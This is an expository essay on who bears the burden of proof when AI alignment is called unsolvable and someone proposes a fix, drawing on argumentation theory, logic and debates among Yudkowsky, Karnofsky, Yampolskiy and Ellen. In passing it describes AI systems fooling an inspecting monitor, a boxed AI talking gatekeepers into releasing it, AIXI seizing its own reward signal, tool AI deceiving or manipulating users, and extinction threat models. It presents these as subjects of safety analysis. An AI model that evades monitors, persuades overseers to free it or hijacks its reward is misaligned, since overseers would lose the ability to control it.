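# Who must prove what when an AI safety problem is called unsolvable and someone proposes a fix

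## What is a burden of proof, and what does it decide?

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim, together with the rule that the other side wins by default if the support is missing. The idea comes from law, where a court must decide a case even when the evidence doesn't settle it, and writers on rhetoric and philosophy later applied it to ordinary argument. AI safety researchers also appeal to it, often when one of them calls a problem unsolvable and another proposes a way to solve it.

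Two hypothetical researchers, A and B, are discussing alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A says that nobody will ever align a system much more capable than the people checking its work, because such a system could always mislead them. B sketches a design in which a separate, simpler program inspects every action the system plans and blocks any that nobody authorised. A replies that the sketch is worthless until B proves that the system cannot fool the inspecting program. B replies that A has never proved that the system can, and that people who call a problem impossible ought to prove it.

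A claims that a problem cannot be solved, whether in principle, in practice or in the time available (an intractability claim). B claims that a named design would solve a problem, or a stated part of it (a feasibility claim). Each also makes a claim about procedure, that the other has to do the proving and loses if they don't.

### How courts use it

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) explains that lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a claim to deserve an answer. If a party fails to meet it, the judge can decide the issue against them without sending it to the jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to win the point in the end, so an unresolved dispute counts against whoever bears it. The burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial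 as each side brings evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays on one party throughout. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. A civil claimant usually needs a preponderance of the evidence (roughly, "more likely than not"), some civil cases require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Walton and Macagno discuss a non-courtroom example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. An owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a rival wants the investor to keep out. The investor will pay only if he learns that the property is profitable. If he stays in doubt, he keeps his money, so the rival can win without saying anything. Silence is still risky, because the rival cannot tell how little it might take to persuade the investor. Wigmore called the owner's burden the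 "risk of nonpersuasion". The default, meaning what people believe or do while neither side has met its burden, is that the investor does not pay. A and B's argument has no equivalent of the investor, who has a decision to make and a known fallback.

*Understanding Evidence*, an American textbook, gives three grounds for deciding who bears the burden of proof: policy, possession of evidence, and probabilities (*Allocation of Burdens*, 2018). Policy covers cases like the presumption of innocence. Because of possession of evidence, a court will not ordinarily make a party prove facts that only the opponent knows. The fallback rule is that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims.

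### When both sides assert something

Outside court, people usually appeal to the maxim, Roman in origin, that whoever asserts must prove. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) reports a modern version from the rhetorician Gary Cronkhite, in which the party who starts a dispute takes on the burden of proof and the position under attack gets the benefit of the doubt.

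The maxim works well enough when one person asserts and the other merely doubts. Walton and Macagno call this a dissent, in which the proponent has to prove something and the respondent only has to raise enough doubt. In what they call a dispute, each side has its own thesis, so the maxim puts a burden on both and lets neither win by default. A and B are in roughly that position, though their theses aren't exact opposites, since the problem might be soluble and B's design still useless. Cronkhite's rule, which goes by who started the argument, is no better. If B had described the design first and A had answered that no design could work, the rule would put the burden on the other person even though the evidence would be the same. A can avoid the burden by retreating from "no design can work" to "I doubt that yours does", which leaves only B asserting anything, but A then gives up the claim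 that the problem is intractable.

Other tie-breakers tend to cancel out. The philosopher William Lycan held that a theorist who calls something impossible, when it is not obviously so, "owes us an argument". This rule favours B, at least if A means strict impossibility and not just that nobody will find a solution in time. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) quotes Lycan, but also says that the duty to argue typically falls on whoever announces something controversial or revolutionary, such as cold fusion. Among people who think alignment is very hard, this second rule favours A.

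At this point both sides are prone to argue from ignorance, treating the lack of proof against a claim as proof for it. Walton and Macagno quote the legal theorist Richard Gaskins's summary of this argument: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". B would be wrong to conclude that the problem is solvable just because nobody has shown it to be impossible, and A would be wrong to conclude that the design must fail just because nobody has shown that it works.

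The argument does have a respectable relative. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that some versions are legitimate inductive reasoning, and that the textbook specimens are merely weak. A good deal depends on whether the search would have found something if there had been something to find. Suppose a team looks for a fatal flaw in B's design and finds none. Let p be the probability of a flaw before the search, and d the chance that the team would find the flaw if it existed. If the team never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after the empty search is

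p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the odds start even, a thorough search (d = 0.9) that finds nothing brings the probability down to about 9%, and a cursory one (d = 0.1) only to about 47%. The same arithmetic applies if A cites years of failed attempts at alignment. Those failures are evidence of intractability to the extent that a solution, if there were one, would have been found by now. A and B could at least look into how good the searches were.

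Sometimes a party cannot prove a claim even when it is true. Lawyers call the proof demanded in such cases *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. For example, a firm may hold a patent on a manufacturing process and find a competitor selling the same product, but be unable to see how the competitor makes it. One remedy is to reverse the burden, so that the court presumes the competitor copied the process unless it shows that it used another. The alternative is to give the patent-holder a right to get the information from the competitor.

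Reversing the burden makes sense for the patent because the competitor can easily say how he makes his product. Neither A nor B has such an easy proof, though both could ask for the reversal, since A would otherwise have to rule out every possible design and B every possible way of fooling the inspector. The disclosure remedy suits their dispute better, because B knows the details of the design and can let A examine them.

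### Whether burdens belong to inquiry at all

Discussions of the burden of proof usually start with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. In *Elements of Rhetoric*, he described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground" that holds until somebody produces a sufficient reason against it, even if it isn't probable. According to Godden and Walton, Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that nobody has the authority to lay down such rules outside special institutions. If someone misplaces the burden in ordinary argument, the only penalty is that the assertion goes untested and an inquiring audience stays unconvinced. That seems to be what happens to A and B.

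Courts also need burdens of proof because they deliberately exclude some information, which researchers mostly don't do. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), an essay on Gaskins, quotes his explanation that judges shut out self-serving statements, third-hand reports and lay guesses on technical matters, and that burden rules compensate for the resulting ignorance. Gaskins worried that skilled advocates exploit those rules, in court and increasingly in public debate. The evidence scholar Ronald Allen replied, in Walton and Macagno's summary, that arguing from ignorance is legitimate in litigation because a court must decide under uncertainty and everyone knows the standards of proof in advance. Allen's reply is a good defence of courts, but it doesn't help A and B much because they have agreed on no standard.

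Nicholas Rescher and Douglas Walton both tried to define the role of burdens in conversation. On Godden and Walton's account, Rescher separated the burden of supporting a thesis, which falls on whoever first asserts it, from a burden of replying, which falls on the other side once weighty evidence has been given. A presumption determines which claim stands in the meantime, generally the most plausible of the rivals. Walton treated presumption as a move in a dialogue, between an assumption and an assertion. One party puts a proposition forward without proof, and the other may reject it immediately. If the other party doesn't, both are committed to it, and anyone who later wants to withdraw it has to give a reason, such as new evidence or exceptional circumstances.

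So B might ask A to grant, for now, that the inspector sees every planned action. If A agrees, they can discuss whether the inspector could judge what it sees. Godden and Walton point out that a presumption is as easy to make as an assumption and as useful as an assertion, so an astute opponent would refuse every one, and the device works only with some goodwill. They also give presumptions modest force. The reversed burden is normally one of production, and overturning a presumption leaves the claim itself open.

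In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) say that unequal burdens are rarely legitimate. When people argue to find out what is true, the burden is "on all of us alike". Trials and debating contests have other aims. As an example, they cite a New Zealand court that dismissed a cannabis charge because the search was illegal, although the police had found the drug in the man's pocket.

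Safety is another exception. Dare and Kingsbury give the example of a handyman who comes to clean some gutters with a ladder that is too short. If the householder offers a longer one and says it is safe, the householder should have to show that it is. The maxim gives the same answer, because the householder made the assertion, but Dare and Kingsbury think the real reason is the risk, since a fall matters far more than a dirty gutter.

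They allow a few exceptions within truth-seeking as well, where an unequal burden helps bring out the facts. Taxpayers must prove their income because they hold the records. A used-car buyer must look for faults because the seller has a motive to keep quiet about them. B resembles both the taxpayer and the seller, because B knows the design best and has the most reason to overlook its faults. That suggests B should provide the details and someone else should look for the faults.

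Aijaz and colleagues distinguish the burden of having evidence from the burden of providing it. Where only truth is at stake, they agree that everyone has an equal duty to have evidence. The duty to provide it can still fall more heavily on one side, since it would waste limited time to re-argue the extinction of the dinosaurs for everyone who denies it. Most working scientists would naturally see no good reason to resist this distinction, and it resolves part of the disagreement between A and B. A may be entitled to wait for B's details before answering, but that doesn't entitle A to believe that the design fails.

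*The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) raises a more radical doubt. It argues that courts have to reach practical decisions, whereas people in critical discussion often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief in something, and then it need not matter whether the belief passes any threshold. On this Bayesian view, a reasoner holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. If A gives alignment a 3% chance and B gives it 40%, they should compare evidence and adjust, and there is no contest for either to win by default. This is hard to fault so long as A and B only want to know the truth.

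People often have to act before they know. According to Godden and Walton's summary, Edna Ullmann-Margalit confined presumptions to cases where information is missing or conflicting and someone must still act. People who face no such decision can reserve judgment. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) similarly describes legal presumptions as practical instructions to a court until someone meets an evidentiary burden. A probability alone is not enough to settle what to do, since a handyman who is 60% sure a ladder is safe still has to decide whether to climb it.

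A Bayesian will say that an unequal burden comes from differences in how bad the outcomes would be, and Aijaz and colleagues more or less agree. They derive the unequal burden in the ladder case from expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. They find no unequal burden when a traveller late for an appointment meets a fork in the road and a wrong turn would be equally bad either way. For a lone reasoner, then, the disagreement with the Bayesians may be largely verbal. But the members of a group may never settle on one probability and still have to make one decision, so they need to know what happens if they fail to agree. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the need to decide does not show what the default should be. Choosing the default takes a separate argument, which may be epistemic, moral or procedural.

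### Belief, research and reliance

A default can govern what people believe, what they research, or what they build or rely on. The right default differs for each, and A and B never say which of these they are arguing about.

The history of stomach ulcers shows how much they can differ. In the early 1980s doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid. From 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported evidence that a bacterium, *H. pylori*, was the cause. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of eight it rejected out of 67 submissions. Marshall and Warren ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse the treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame doctors for treating the acid theory as a default belief. They also quote a critic who points out that the acid-suppressing drugs of the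 time healed about 95% of patients within weeks and were remarkably safe, while the antibiotics had real side effects. A doctor could therefore sensibly keep prescribing the old drugs while thinking that the bacterial theory deserved consideration.

When deciding what to believe, neither A's claim nor B's is the default, and anyone without good evidence should stay undecided. Aijaz and colleagues note that a handyman who refuses to climb a ladder need not believe it is unsafe. On their account, research needs less support than belief because the hypothesis only has to be worth exploring. B can meet that standard with a plausible sketch. If funders instead treated A's claim as the default, they would stop the work most likely to refute it.

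If people are going to rely on the inspector, the burden of proof is on B, whatever A has failed to prove, because other people would suffer if the inspector failed. How much evidence B needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The ladder case is simpler in one respect, since the handyman can always stay on the ground. If developers were going to run the system with or without the inspector, B could fairly say that leaving the inspector out is riskier, and would need much less evidence to justify adding it. B would still need the stronger evidence before telling anyone that the system was safe to rely on.

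## Which is harder to establish, "nothing can work" or "this will work"?

Both claims cover a great many cases, although A's sounds larger. A's is about every design that anyone might propose, while B's is about one design, which has to stay safe whatever happens to it. Logical notation makes it easier to compare what each would take to establish.

Let d stand for a design and c for a condition it might face, such as a hardware fault, a forged instruction or an attempt by the system to fool the inspector. Let S(d, c) mean that design d keeps the system safe under condition c. With ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is" and ¬ for "not", the claims are:

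- No design works (A's claim): ∀d ∃c ¬S(d, c). For every design there is a condition under which it fails.
- Some design works: ∃d ∀c S(d, c). There is a design that holds under every condition.
- The inspector works (B's claim): ∀c S(b, c), where b is B's design.

"No design works" and "some design works" are exact opposites, so one of them must be true. B's claim is stronger than "some design works" because B names a specific design.

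A single working design would refute A, and a single failure would refute B, but the failure is easier to produce. A only has to point to one condition under which the inspector goes wrong. B needs a design that works, and can't know that it works without knowing that it holds under every condition, so B's counterexample to A's universal claim involves another universal claim.

Breaking a named design is therefore the easiest thing either of them can do, but it doesn't establish A's claim. Even if A breaks forty designs, another might still work.

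The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. Suppose there are only two designs. One survives a power cut but not a forged instruction, and the reverse is true of the other. Every design then fails under some condition, although for each condition there is a design that survives it. B would overlook this if they answered each objection with a different patch and never showed that one design can include all the patches. A claims more than they need to. A's conclusion allows each design to fail in its own way, but A argues that one thing, a system clever enough to mislead its checkers, defeats them all. If B found a check that such a system couldn't mislead, A's argument would fail, but the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

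### What "cannot" covers

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) answered a claim like A's. Some people had said that "Friendly AI", his name for AI that reliably treats people well, was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. Yudkowsky replied that "cannot" is an enormously strong word, because it is "quantified over every single approach that anyone ever has or ever will think up", and one counterexample is enough to falsify it. His examples are the claims that you cannot build a heavier-than-air flying machine, get useful energy from nuclear reactions or fly to the Moon. Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the reply at length in *On Controllability of AI*.

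The logic is right, but the examples make refutation look easier than it would be for A's claim. A single flight proves that flight is possible, but an AI system that behaves well for a year might still behave badly under some condition it hasn't met. A closer comparison from aviation would be "nobody can build an aeroplane that never crashes", which a successful flight wouldn't refute.

Yudkowsky also points out that calling Friendly AI *theoretically* impossible makes a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. This is a good reply to the broadest version of the claim, but it is weaker against A's version, which covers only systems much more capable than the people checking them. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

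In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky separates two uses of the word "impossible". One means a mathematical proof from specified axioms. The other means "I can't see any way to do that", which he admits is all he had ever meant by it. People who use the word in this weaker sense are reporting that they haven't found a way, and somebody else may search better. A reader suggests public-key encryption as something experts once thought clearly impossible. Anyone may see the coded message and know how the sender encoded it, yet still be unable to read it.

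People who propose designs make the same mistake in reverse when they can't see how a design could fail and conclude that it can't. The page *AI safety mindset* on the reference site Arbital quotes Philip Zimmermann, who invented the encryption program PGP. As a student he devised a cipher that he believed even the best-equipped government agency couldn't crack. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, where cracking it was a homework exercise.

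Yudkowsky's "AI-box" games are another example. He played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, by text to let him out. The first two gatekeepers were sure that nothing he could say would persuade them, but both let him out, at a cost of $10 and $20. His essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes these games and three later ones for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two. A gatekeeper's claim that no argument will work is universal, so a single release refutes it. The gatekeepers who held out showed only that they could resist what he tried that day. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge how he won or whether his approach would work on anyone else.

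In the same essay he calls building Friendly AI impossible, in the sense that nobody sees a way, and says this is why people should be very suspicious of proposals that take only an ordinary effort. That is a fair reason to examine B's sketch closely, particularly if able people have already tried and failed. But it can't replace finding the flaw, because if "impossible" only means that nobody has seen a way, a new proposal might be one.

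### Bridges and ciphers

Arbital's page describes building a bridge, metaphorically, as a Σ₁ ("sigma-one") problem and securing a computer as a Σ₂ problem. The bridge engineer looks for a design that stays up, while the security engineer looks for one that withstands every attack its opponents can carry out.

These labels come from the arithmetic hierarchy, which logicians use to sort statements about whole numbers. A statement's label depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition a computer could check.

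A Σ₁ statement has the form "there is a number such that...". An example is the claim that there is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. A computer could try the even numbers in turn and would eventually find such a number if one existed. The denial, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Goldbach's conjecture, which has the form called Π₁ ("pi-one"). A search could refute it but never confirm it, because there would always be more numbers to try.

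A Σ₂ statement has the form "there is a number such that for every number...". One example is the claim that there is a number beyond which no twin primes occur, where twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If someone making this claim offers one million, a search soon finds 1,000,037 and 1,000,039, so one million is wrong. They offer a billion instead, and the search resumes. If they ever offered a correct number, the search would go on forever without finding a pair, so nobody could tell from the search alone that the number was correct.

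"Some design works" has the same form, with the design corresponding to the proposed number and a successful attack corresponding to a larger pair of twin primes. Once B names the inspector, A can start looking for a way to fool it, and B's claim about that one design is Π₁, like Goldbach's conjecture. A claims that every design has an attack that defeats it, which is like claiming that there is always a larger pair of twin primes. Logicians call this form Π₂, one level more complex than B's claim about the inspector.

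The logical form of a claim doesn't decide how hard it is to prove. "For every number there is a larger prime" has the same form as A's claim, and Euclid proved it in a few lines with a recipe for finding the larger prime. Multiplying together all the primes up to the number and adding one gives a result whose prime factors must all be larger than the number. Goldbach's conjecture has the simpler form, but it has remained unproved since 1742. A needs a recipe that takes any design and produces a condition that defeats it, which would remove the need to examine every design separately. "The system will be cleverer than its checkers" is a start, but A would still have to show that every possible inspector can be fooled and that the system would find out how. Without such a recipe, A's claim is harder to establish than B's, though B's is easier to refute.

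A bridge also has to stand up in every wind and under every load, but engineers can cover most of those conditions with a few calculations. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, says that they rely on choosing the starting conditions and on safety margins. They need one design that they can predict will carry 30-ton vehicles, rather than a way to predict whether an arbitrary structure will, and it does no harm if that bridge could carry more. A bridge that carries the heaviest lorry will normally carry the lighter ones. Attacks on a computer can't be ranked like this, and an intelligent attacker will look for the one that the designer forgot. Arbital notes that even a design that has survived every attack so far has only a probabilistic argument in its favour.

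An AI system isn't necessarily an attacker, and a successful design wouldn't be one, according to Arbital's page. But the page also gives a reason for concern, which is that a system searching hard for the best way to achieve its goal can find options its designer missed, with much the same result as an attack. One example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would train it to do what they wanted by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by taking control of the signal itself. Because Hutter had specified the agent exactly, people could agree that this followed from the specification.

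B could try to make the inspector more like a bridge. Yudkowsky gives computer chips as a precedent. Nobody can predict whether an arbitrary computing system performs multiplication, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. B could likewise have the inspector allow only twenty fixed actions, and B could then work through what each might do. This would make B's universal claim much easier to support, but the system could do only those twenty things.

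### Which claim is in dispute

People who say that a problem is unsolvable, or that a design solves it, may mean any of several things. The table lists five claims from A's side, then three from B's, with each group ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No safe design exists | A proof that covers every possible design, from assumptions that hold for real systems | One design that holds under every condition, or a proof that there is one |
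| No design can be proved safe | A proof that every design lacks a proof of safety | One design with a sound proof of safety; a safe design without a proof would not be enough |
| No safe design will be found in time | Strictly, only the deadline passing; before then, a forecast from the rate of progress and the time left | A safe design before the deadline |
| Every design in this class fails | An argument from some feature that the whole class shares | One member of the class that works |
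| This design fails | One failure under a condition it has to handle | A proof that it handles all of them; long testing would only make the claim less likely |
| Some safe design exists | One design that holds under every condition, or a proof that there is one | A proof that no safe design exists |
| This design is safe under listed assumptions | A sound argument from the assumptions to safety | One failure while all the assumptions hold |
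| This design lowers the failure rate | A fair comparison of failures with and without it | A fair comparison that shows no drop |

If no safe design exists, the other four claims on A's side follow, but those four mostly don't follow from one another. For example, researchers might find a safe design in time even if it's impossible to prove any design safe. Claims on opposite sides can also both be true. The inspector might halve the number of harmful actions even if no design could prevent them all, so a good result in B's tests wouldn't refute A's strongest claim.

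Safety under listed assumptions is often the best anyone can offer. Arbital's page gives the example of RSA encryption, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Nobody has proved that this is hard for ordinary computers, and it is known not to be hard enough for quantum ones. Cryptographers have mathematical reasons to trust the assumption for ordinary computers, and anyone relying on RSA can see what they are trusting. If an assumption turns out to be false, the conditional claim is still true, but users lose their protection.

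A's strongest claim depends on what counts as a design and what counts as safe. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) cites Pierre Wantzel's 1837 proof that no one can trisect a general angle with compass and straightedge. It becomes possible if the straightedge has two marks on it. Similarly, even if A proved that no program can judge every plan correctly, B could still build an inspector that blocks any plan it can't judge.

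Yampolskiy argues for impossibility in the mathematical sense, but he sets the standard at "100% Safe AI" and considers only what he sees as the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chooses the hardest case because a solution to it would also handle the easier ones. That makes sense when looking for a solution, but showing that the hardest case is impossible doesn't show that the easier ones are, and he acknowledges that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully verified. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that "complete control" is unattainable, meaning that people can't both fully predict what the AI does and have it meet every safety requirement. That is a weaker claim than saying no safe design exists, because a system might be safe without being fully predictable, just as people can predict that they will lose to a stronger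 chess player without being able to predict that player's moves.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, but he writes in a preliminary point, numbered −1, that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice. He argues that nobody is on course to find those ideas in time and get them right on the first try that matters, when a failure would leave no one to try again.

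Yudkowsky also asks for far less safety than Yampolskiy does. He would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Both men are pessimists, but their claims don't support each other. Yudkowsky's much lower standard could still be achievable even if perfect safety were proved impossible, and a missed deadline wouldn't show that perfect safety is impossible.

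Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, so pointing out that he hasn't proved it impossible doesn't answer him. A proof that some safe design exists wouldn't refute him either, because he already believes that one does. Better replies would be a design that works, or good evidence that researchers will have more time or more tries than he expects. A weakness of his claim is that it is a forecast, and by his account nobody would survive to confirm it.

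Some of the numbered points in the list do reject whole classes of proposal. In point 7, Yudkowsky says there is no "pivotal weak act", his term for a task that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, but that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A single example would prove him wrong. In point 10, he argues that if a system is aligned by training it under safe conditions, the training must carry over to very different, dangerous conditions, and that many naive proposals never explain how it would. If B intends to train the inspector on the plans of weaker systems, B has to answer that point, even though Yudkowsky agrees with B that the problem can be solved in principle.

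## How have AI safety researchers argued over who must prove what?

Ten years before he published *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had to answer a demand for proof himself. He worked at the Singularity Institute (SI), the charity that later became MIRI. SI hoped to work out how to build Friendly AI before anyone built dangerous AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to SI.

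### Tool AI

Karnofsky thought SI was neglecting a safer kind of system, which he called a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the user decide whether to take it. A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and explains the calculation to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can leave out that last step wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI unless someone gave a reason not to.

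He thought SI had never given one. He found almost no public writing arguing that AGI would have to be an agent. SI's supporters often referred him to a paper on the goals an AGI is likely to have, but the paper's definition of AI already included acting in the world to achieve goals. He granted that his own objections weren't a tight case, and blamed the vagueness of what he was objecting to. Later, in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, he wrote that "the burden of formalization is on SI here". Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, had read a draft and said that some of the complaints were correct and that SI hadn't answered the others, including the one about tools, in clear writing.

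Yudkowsky denied that this silence was negligent. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other pioneers of AI had never proposed tools as the obvious answer, and the leading textbook discussed the risks of AI for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. Other people thought different answers were obvious, such as merging humans with machines. Tool AI might be the right suggestion, he said, but it wasn't so obviously right that SI should have discussed it already. That seems fair, since nobody can answer every proposal before somebody makes it. It wouldn't have excused ignoring Karnofsky's version once he had spelled it out, but Yudkowsky did respond to it.

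Karnofsky had sketched a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts the result, scores it and reports the winner. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. The sketch didn't explain how the program would know what the user wanted, predict consequences, find good plans without trying them all, or explain its choice. Explaining a choice is harder than it sounds, because the full reason a chess program recommends moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. Programmers could make the system prefer plans that people understand, but then much would depend on exactly what the score rewards. A system scored on good results might tell the user something false because believing it leads to a good result, and one scored on the user's happiness might talk the user into taking drugs.

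Yudkowsky also described how he thought such arguments should go. The designer offers a specification, Yudkowsky points to the vague parts, and once the designer has made them precise enough, he shows a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. A neutral judge is needed because, in his experience, most inventors reply that they didn't mean that. This is a better arrangement than anything A and B have come up with, because the designer has to say what the design is, the critic has to find the fault, and neither decides who won. But Yudkowsky was also promising to break *any* specification, including ones nobody had written yet, based only on past experience. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestions, which was roughly the question Karnofsky had raised.

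In the comments, Karnofsky tried to be more precise by describing a tool version of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its next sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody knows what the contents of those programs refer to, so the tool would have no readable consequences to show a user. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't process information the way he does, but its makers still gave it a usable display. Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the precedent that suits it.

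Karnofsky then asked for examples of existing software where building a tool and trying it out hadn't been good enough. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code. Cryptographic libraries are a good example. They seem to be tools by Karnofsky's definition, because they only compute things and return the results, but people can't find out whether a library is secure just by using it.

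The two men swapped roles when they came to Friendly AI. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if SI considered its safety argument airtight and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He said he had no tight argument for this. He relied on the observation that complex plans generally fail when nobody can test them along the way, and on Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong definition of security.

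Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what all those people would miss. He said that the human brain is complicated but not infinitely so, and that people want a limited number of things. That shows the problem is finite, but a hundred checkers can still fail on a finite problem. He was right, though, that a figure like 90% needs support. The record of cryptographic proofs provides some, but not enough to justify a particular number.

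So Karnofsky was making something close to an intractability claim about Friendly AI and a feasibility claim about tools, and he had less support for either than he wanted SI to have for its own claims. Since then, developers have trained models to predict text and then connected them to software that acts. This supports Karnofsky's view that a system can calculate without acting, but it weakens the idea that people would leave it that way. He had considered that developers might build agents in a race for power, but he thought security measures were the way to stop them, and he didn't see why such people would use SI's theory.

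### A proof of solvability first

Yampolskiy wants the whole field to justify its existence, a broader demand than Karnofsky's that SI justify one assumption. He says work on controlling highly capable AI assumes that the problem is solvable, but nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it is. He calls it "standard practice in computer science" to show that a problem isn't unsolvable before spending resources on it. In his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he concludes that nobody should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without a proof that the control problem is solvable.

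The premise has some merit. A programmer who recognises a delivery firm's routing problem as a version of the travelling salesman problem won't spend months looking for a method that always finds the shortest route quickly. Nobody knows of one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so the programmer settles for nearly the shortest routes. But the programmer is just comparing a new problem with a list of problems known to be hard, which might take an afternoon. If the problem isn't on the list, the programmer has learned only that nobody has ruled out a solution yet, which is far less than Yampolskiy asks for.

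An actual proof of solvability is harder to get in advance, because the usual way to prove that a computing problem can be solved is to write down a method that solves it. There are rare exceptions, which depend on an exact statement of the problem. In the 1980s, for example, mathematicians proved that there is a fast test for whether a network can fit into space without any knotted loops, although nobody then knew of any test, fast or slow. Developers of speech recognition worked for decades without a proof that computers could transcribe speech, and it is hard to see how anyone could have stated the task precisely enough to prove it. The Wright brothers also had no proof that they could build a flying machine, though birds showed that flight was possible.

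Computer scientists therefore don't generally prove that a problem is solvable before they start work on it, and other engineers seem to do so even less. In fields where failures kill people, regulators want evidence that a particular reactor or airliner is safe before anyone operates it, but they don't ask for proof that safe reactors are possible before letting anyone research reactor safety. This precedent gives Yampolskiy some support for a rule against building superintelligence without strong evidence that it is safe, but none for requiring a proof of solvability before safety research can begin.

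Yampolskiy collects dozens of definitions of the control problem and combines them into the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He wants a proof about whether this problem is solvable, but nobody could prove it either way without first deciding what counts as control and what counts as safe. He also says that Yudkowsky "correctly insists" on studying the problem in detail before giving up on it. This is hard to reconcile with a rule against spending resources until somebody has shown the problem to be solvable, unless the only research he would allow at first is into solvability.

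A common reply to Yampolskiy is that his version of control is more than anyone needs. A commenter in *Is AI Alignment Impossible?*, a forum thread about his paper, thought that the kinds of control he describes might well be impossible, but that people could still build AI that makes the future much better than it would otherwise be. If so, the lack of a proof of full control is no reason to give up on the lesser goal. Yampolskiy would answer that there is no such thing as partial safety when human existence is at stake. This disagreement is about what level of safety is enough, so it would remain even if both sides agreed on who had to prove what.

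A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* also put the burden of proof on people who say they can align superintelligence, and objected to the assumption that sceptics must prove it is an existential risk. The commenter separately claimed that nobody could have direct insight into the mind of anything more intelligent than themselves. That is a universal claim, which the commenter would have to support.

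### Unsolved or unsolvable?

Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, quotes Yampolskiy's remark about standard practice and makes a more modest request. Funders had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research that only makes sense if the control problem has a solution. Ellen asks whether it would be prudent to spend a few million on the hypothesis that no solution exists before they spend hundreds of millions more on that research.

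This request is only for a share of the research money, and it can be justified even if the chance of success is low. Suppose $3 million of work has a probability q of finding a sound proof of impossibility, and the proof would save $200 million of wasted research. The work pays for itself if q is above 3/200, or 1.5%. This crude estimate leaves out the benefit of knowing that nobody should build the system, which would be much larger than the savings. But if the proof ruled out only perfect control, most of the $200 million would still be well spent.

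Ellen thinks the negative hypothesis is true, and credits the technical argument to his mentor, Forrest Landry. By AGI they mean machinery that learns and can maintain and replace its own parts without people. They argue that to keep such machinery safe, a control system would have to detect what is happening in the world, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with what people need, and correct the difference. Each step misses something, and these errors accumulate. Effects that help the machinery's parts persist and multiply will tend to become more common, regardless of what anyone intended. Those parts need conditions that would kill people, such as the temperatures above 1,400 °C required to make silicon for chips. Ellen concludes that AGI would necessarily end in human extinction, and reports Landry's estimate that it would wipe out the wider ecosystem in less than 500 years.

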